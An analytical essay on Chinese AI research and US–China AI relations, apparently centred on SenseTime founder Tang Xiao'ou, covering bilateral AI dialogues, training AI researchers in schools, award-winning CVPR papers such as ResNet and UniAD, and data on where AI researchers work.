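When the presidents of China and the United States met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). An earlier dialogue had opened in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. CISS and the Brookings Institution in Washington have also held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019, the month the United States added SenseTime to its Entity List.

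When Tang argued for cooperation, he spoke of what researchers could achieve together. The later CISS essays mostly start from dangers that neither country can contain alone. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, worries that one side will mistake an AI-enabled cyberattack or a malfunction for deliberate escalation. Dong Ting proposes giving the two governments a few hours to check a suspicious video before they react, through an arrangement like the Cold War hotline. Qi Haotian of Peking University wants a military channel to establish whether a dangerous anomaly is real, and to leave blame for later.

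Distrust weakens this reasoning less than it weakened Tang's, because rivals who would never fund each other's laboratories still have an interest in avoiding an accidental war. It also requires much less cooperation. Sun Chenghao, another CISS researcher, concedes that the two sides cannot be open with each other about nuclear weapons in the near future and looks for progress in other fields first.

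Some people still argue much as Tang did. At the Boao Forum in March 2025, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said the world was "wide enough" for China and the United States to develop AI together (Cheng, 2025, *AI advances not domain of single player*). That week the United States had placed export restrictions on dozens more Chinese organisations, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. At the same forum, Zheng Yongnian of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, called such measures unwise because they push China to invest in its own technology. He thought the United States might depend on original Chinese work in some fields within 10 to 15 years.

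Xiao made a broader case in CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (August 2026). She contrasted a view of AI as a strategic asset, which countries guard with export controls and alliances, with a view of it as a global public good, which she credited to China. The contrast is overstated, since China also guards its position. In January 2026, Campbell cited reports that Beijing was blocking imports of Nvidia's H200 chip, presumably to create demand for Chinese chips, even though Washington had just agreed to let Chinese companies buy it.

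Zhu Song-chun, a computer vision and AI researcher whose work had received $30 million in US federal grants, left the University of California, Los Angeles, for Beijing in 2020. One reason he gave was the China Initiative, a programme under which the US government investigated hundreds of Chinese-American academics for alleged espionage. Microsoft, which once employed Tang at its Beijing laboratory, has sharply reduced its operations in China under pressure from Washington.

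However, in July 2026 the WAIC added an academic conference, chaired by the computer scientist Andrew Yao and attended by researchers from countries including the United States, Japan, Singapore and France. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC Academic to give China a bigger role in the global AI arena* (2026) reports that the conference accepted 57 of 282 submitted papers. ICCV accepted about eight times as many in 2013.

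## 2018 to 2023: training researchers, and what Chinese prize papers show

Tang thought that trained people would decide the competition in AI. The magazine *China Entrepreneur*, in an article that SenseTime excerpted after his death, reported him as saying that the field's core competitive strength is its stock of talent. He seems to have left no detailed argument for this, but a sensible one is that methods spread quickly, while someone who might invent the next one first needs a decade or so of school and university. A country that has neglected training therefore cannot quickly fix the shortage by spending money.

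### From a schoolbook to state policy

In his 2018 speech, Tang began with schools. SenseTime had produced an AI textbook for upper secondary pupils with East China Normal University and a Shanghai secondary school. According to the transcript from Fujian University of Technology, he called it the first in the world and said nearly a hundred Chinese schools had adopted it. China then had about 13,700 upper secondary schools, so this was less than 1% of them. Adoption can also mean anything from a compulsory course to an after-school club.

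Tang relied on the alliances with MIT and other universities for top researchers. The wider alliance left a thin record, but it was still active in July 2020, after the first US sanctions on SenseTime, when it co-hosted a WAIC forum on training AI researchers (People's Daily Online, 2020). Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering advised the forum to attend to both the research frontier and the country's urgent practical needs, and to work from applications to models and from models to theory. His advice is one answer to the conflict between serving customers and doing original research, which Tang had left unresolved.

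Teaching AI in schools has since become state policy. In November 2024 the Education Ministry told primary and secondary schools to strengthen AI teaching to build a reserve of talent, according to Xiong Yongchang (2025), the head of Beijing 101 Middle School. His school had started in 2019, with basic courses, research projects and partners from universities and companies. In May 2026 Tsinghua University and Tencent, under the ministry's guidance, released teaching materials for all three stages of school, according to Tsinghua University Press' *AIGE "Ten Lectures" and "Hundred Questions" Released* (2026). It is too early to see any effect on research, because a pupil who used Tang's textbook at 16 is now about 24, and few people have finished a doctorate by that age.

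### "Hello, Shanghai"

Tang gave his last WAIC speech on 6 July 2023, at an opening ceremony where Elon Musk and Yann LeCun also spoke. In the speech, titled 你好，上海 ("Hello, Shanghai"), he told the story of AI through three of his former students. *Xinmin Evening News* (2023) summarised the story as the growth of a tree. Wang Xiaogang scattered many original seeds in the first years of deep learning, He Kaiming made the roots firm and deep, and Lin Dahua brought out the branches and leaves with large models. Tang added that a new generation of students had made a successful start in Shanghai. The line "China will not fall behind", which the newspaper also printed, came from young researchers in the city, not from Tang.

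He also presented CityNeRF, a technique for building a three-dimensional model of a whole city from photographs. In a demonstration at the conference, Lin clicked on a chimney and typed "Eiffel Tower", and the tower replaced the chimney. Lin said the idea came before similar work at Google and Carnegie Mellon. The CityNeRF paper did appear first, in December 2021, ten days before Carnegie Mellon's and two months before Google's.

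The three careers were less confined to China than the tree suggests. Wang and Lin both studied at the University of Science and Technology of China, then with Tang in Hong Kong, and took doctorates at MIT before returning to help found SenseTime. By 2023 Wang ran the company's car business, and Lin was a leading scientist at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to a conference programme from OpenDriveLab, a research group there. He Kaiming trained entirely in China, at Tsinghua and under Tang, and worked at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory before moving to Facebook in California in 2016. When Tang praised him in Shanghai, he was still working for an American company, and in 2024 he joined MIT.

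### Two earlier prizes

He Kaiming was the first author of two papers that won the best-paper award at CVPR. He wrote the first, in 2009, with Tang and with Sun Jian of Microsoft Research Asia. CUHK (2009) announced that no Asian had won the award before in the conference's 25 years, and that the paper had beaten 1,464 submissions to the year's only award.

*Single Image Haze Removal Using Dark Channel Prior*, by He, Sun and Tang, shows how to remove haze from a single photograph. Haze changes each point of a picture according to *I* = *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*), where *I* is the colour the camera records, *J* the true colour of the scene, *A* the colour of the haze, and *t* the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera. One photograph supplies only *I*, so many combinations of *J* and *t* fit it. He, Sun and Tang observed that in clear outdoor pictures almost every small patch contains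 some pixels that are nearly black in red, green or blue. *J* is close to zero for those pixels in that colour, so any brightness recorded there must come from haze. The amount of haze gives *t*, and the equation then gives the true colours. The method needs no neural network, and because *t* falls steadily with distance, it also produces a rough depth map.

The 2016 prize went to ResNet, which He Kaiming developed in Beijing with Zhang Xiangyu, Ren Shaoqing and Sun Jian, all then at Microsoft. Researchers had found that beyond a certain depth, adding layers made a network worse even on the pictures it had trained on. In ResNet, each block of layers computes a correction *F*(*x*) and adds it to its input *x*. If no correction is useful, the block can keep *F* near zero and pass the input on almost unchanged. The group trained networks of up to 152 layers this way and achieved an error rate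 of 3.6 per cent at the ImageNet contest, compared with 15 per cent for the Toronto network three years earlier.

### The 2023 prize: driving as one problem

In *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained all the stages of driving software together as one network, UniAD, with the car's final path as the goal. Most systems use separate programs to detect other vehicles, follow them, map the lanes, predict what everyone will do and choose a path. Engineers train each program to do well on its own task, and errors made early on accumulate.

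UniAD first turns the images from the car's cameras into a view from above. A tracking module then assigns each vehicle or pedestrian a "query", a list of numbers that follows it over time, and a mapping module does the same for lanes and crossings. A third module uses these queries to forecast several possible paths for each vehicle and pedestrian, including the car itself. A fourth predicts which squares of ground will be occupied. The planner combines the car's own query with a command to turn left, turn right or go straight, proposes a path, and shifts it away from the occupied squares. A query carries more information than a box around a vehicle, so later modules can sometimes make up for earlier mistakes. In CVPR's *Insights into Top Paper Nominee* (2023), the authors mentioned cases where the system planned a reasonable path despite failing to detect an important vehicle.

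The researchers tested UniAD on nuScenes, a public collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. Its planned path was on average 1.03 metres from the one the human driver had taken, compared with 2.11 metres for ST-P3, an earlier system that also used only cameras. Its rate of planned collisions was 0.31 per cent, compared with 0.71 for ST-P3. Comparing versions that the group trained itself is more informative. A planner without the other modules had a collision rate of 0.77 per cent. Adding modules that shared a network but did not feed into one another raised the rate to 0.94 per cent, while linking them as in UniAD lowered it to 0.43, so the gain came from how the modules were connected.

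Some of the publicity overstated the paper's results. 郜阳 (2023), a reporter for *Xinmin Evening News*, wrote that UniAD achieved the best performance in the field on every task. But an older tracking method was still slightly better, as Hu and colleagues acknowledged, and other systems mapped crossings and lane dividers more accurately. The authors also reported that UniAD had failures with large trucks and trailers and needed a lot of computing power.

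A bigger limitation is that UniAD had only open-loop results, as *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out. In an open-loop test the system plans against a recording, so its decisions don't affect what happens next and it never has to recover from its own mistakes. UniAD's lead was also short. The system in *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) ran 3.4 times as fast as UniAD and cut the collision rate three seconds ahead from 0.71 to 0.43 per cent. Even so, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey from August 2026, still treats UniAD as a conceptual turning point.

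### Was it the first Chinese best paper?

The news site Huanqiu (环球网) credited the prize to Tang's "team" in its report *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕* (2023). The sixteen authors worked at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Wuhan University and SenseTime. Tang was not one of them, but he directed the laboratory and had founded SenseTime. Huanqiu added that this was the first paper written entirely by Chinese scholars to win such a prize at any of the three top vision conferences.

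That is wrong, because the 2009 and 2016 papers also had only Chinese authors. Huanqiu made the claim in its own voice, in a paragraph about Tang's speech. Tang was one of the 2009 winners, so it would have been odd for him to make it.

An earlier version of the claim was about institutions. Two days after the award, 郜阳 called the paper the first in nearly ten years to win at the three conferences with a Chinese academic institution listed first. The claim needs "nearly ten years" because the 2009 paper also listed CUHK first, and "Chinese academic institution" because ResNet's authors worked for Microsoft. Huanqiu apparently turned this statement about institutions into one about people.

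### What prizes and paper counts miss

A best-paper prize is good evidence that specialists found a paper outstanding when it appeared. In 2023 the committee chose twelve candidates from more than 9,000 submissions and gave the top award to two, according to CVPR (2023). The other winner, "Visual Programming", came from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. With so few winners a year, one prize is weak evidence about a whole country. Influence over a longer period is a better guide, and in 2025 *Nature* ranked ResNet as the most cited paper of the century so far. Whether to credit China, where the authors trained and worked, or the American company that paid them depends on the purpose of the country ranking.

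Paper counts have a similar problem. SenseTime (2023) put its share of that year's conference at 54 of 2,369 accepted papers, or 2.3 per cent, but that figure includes papers from its joint laboratories. Three institutions can each count UniAD, so their totals overlap.

Neither measure covers work that companies keep secret or work in other fields. UniAD won its prize while the United States led in language models, and OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. A country could have won every vision prize that summer and still been behind in language models, which mattered more than any other technology.

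In a broader index presented at the 2023 WAIC, a Chinese government research institute ranked China second in the world in AI for the third year running, *Xinmin Evening News* reported. China came first in AI patents but did poorly on the quality and openness of public data, which fits badly with China's advantage in applying AI.

### Where the researchers are

Figures on where researchers train and work are a more direct test of Tang's argument. The American think tank MacroPolo traced researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, the conference formerly called NIPS. Of these, 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States. But 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China, up from 11 per cent three years earlier. Among roughly the top 2 per cent of the field, 57 per cent worked in the United States and 12 per cent in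 China.

China was thus training far more leading researchers than it employed, and those who had left were not coming back in large numbers. In late 2025 the Carnegie Endowment found that of 100 top Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one. China's gains have probably come more from people who never left than from people who returned.

DeepSeek is the clearest example. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution published a study of about 200 researchers credited on the company's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had since returned to China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the world's top 50 researchers might not be in China, but that perhaps his company could develop such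 people itself.

This is good evidence, better than the prizes, for Tang's belief that China could train first-rate researchers at home. It is weaker evidence that talent decides the competition. In the same interview, Liang said that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. An American laboratory can also use DeepSeek's efficient methods, and run them on far more chips.
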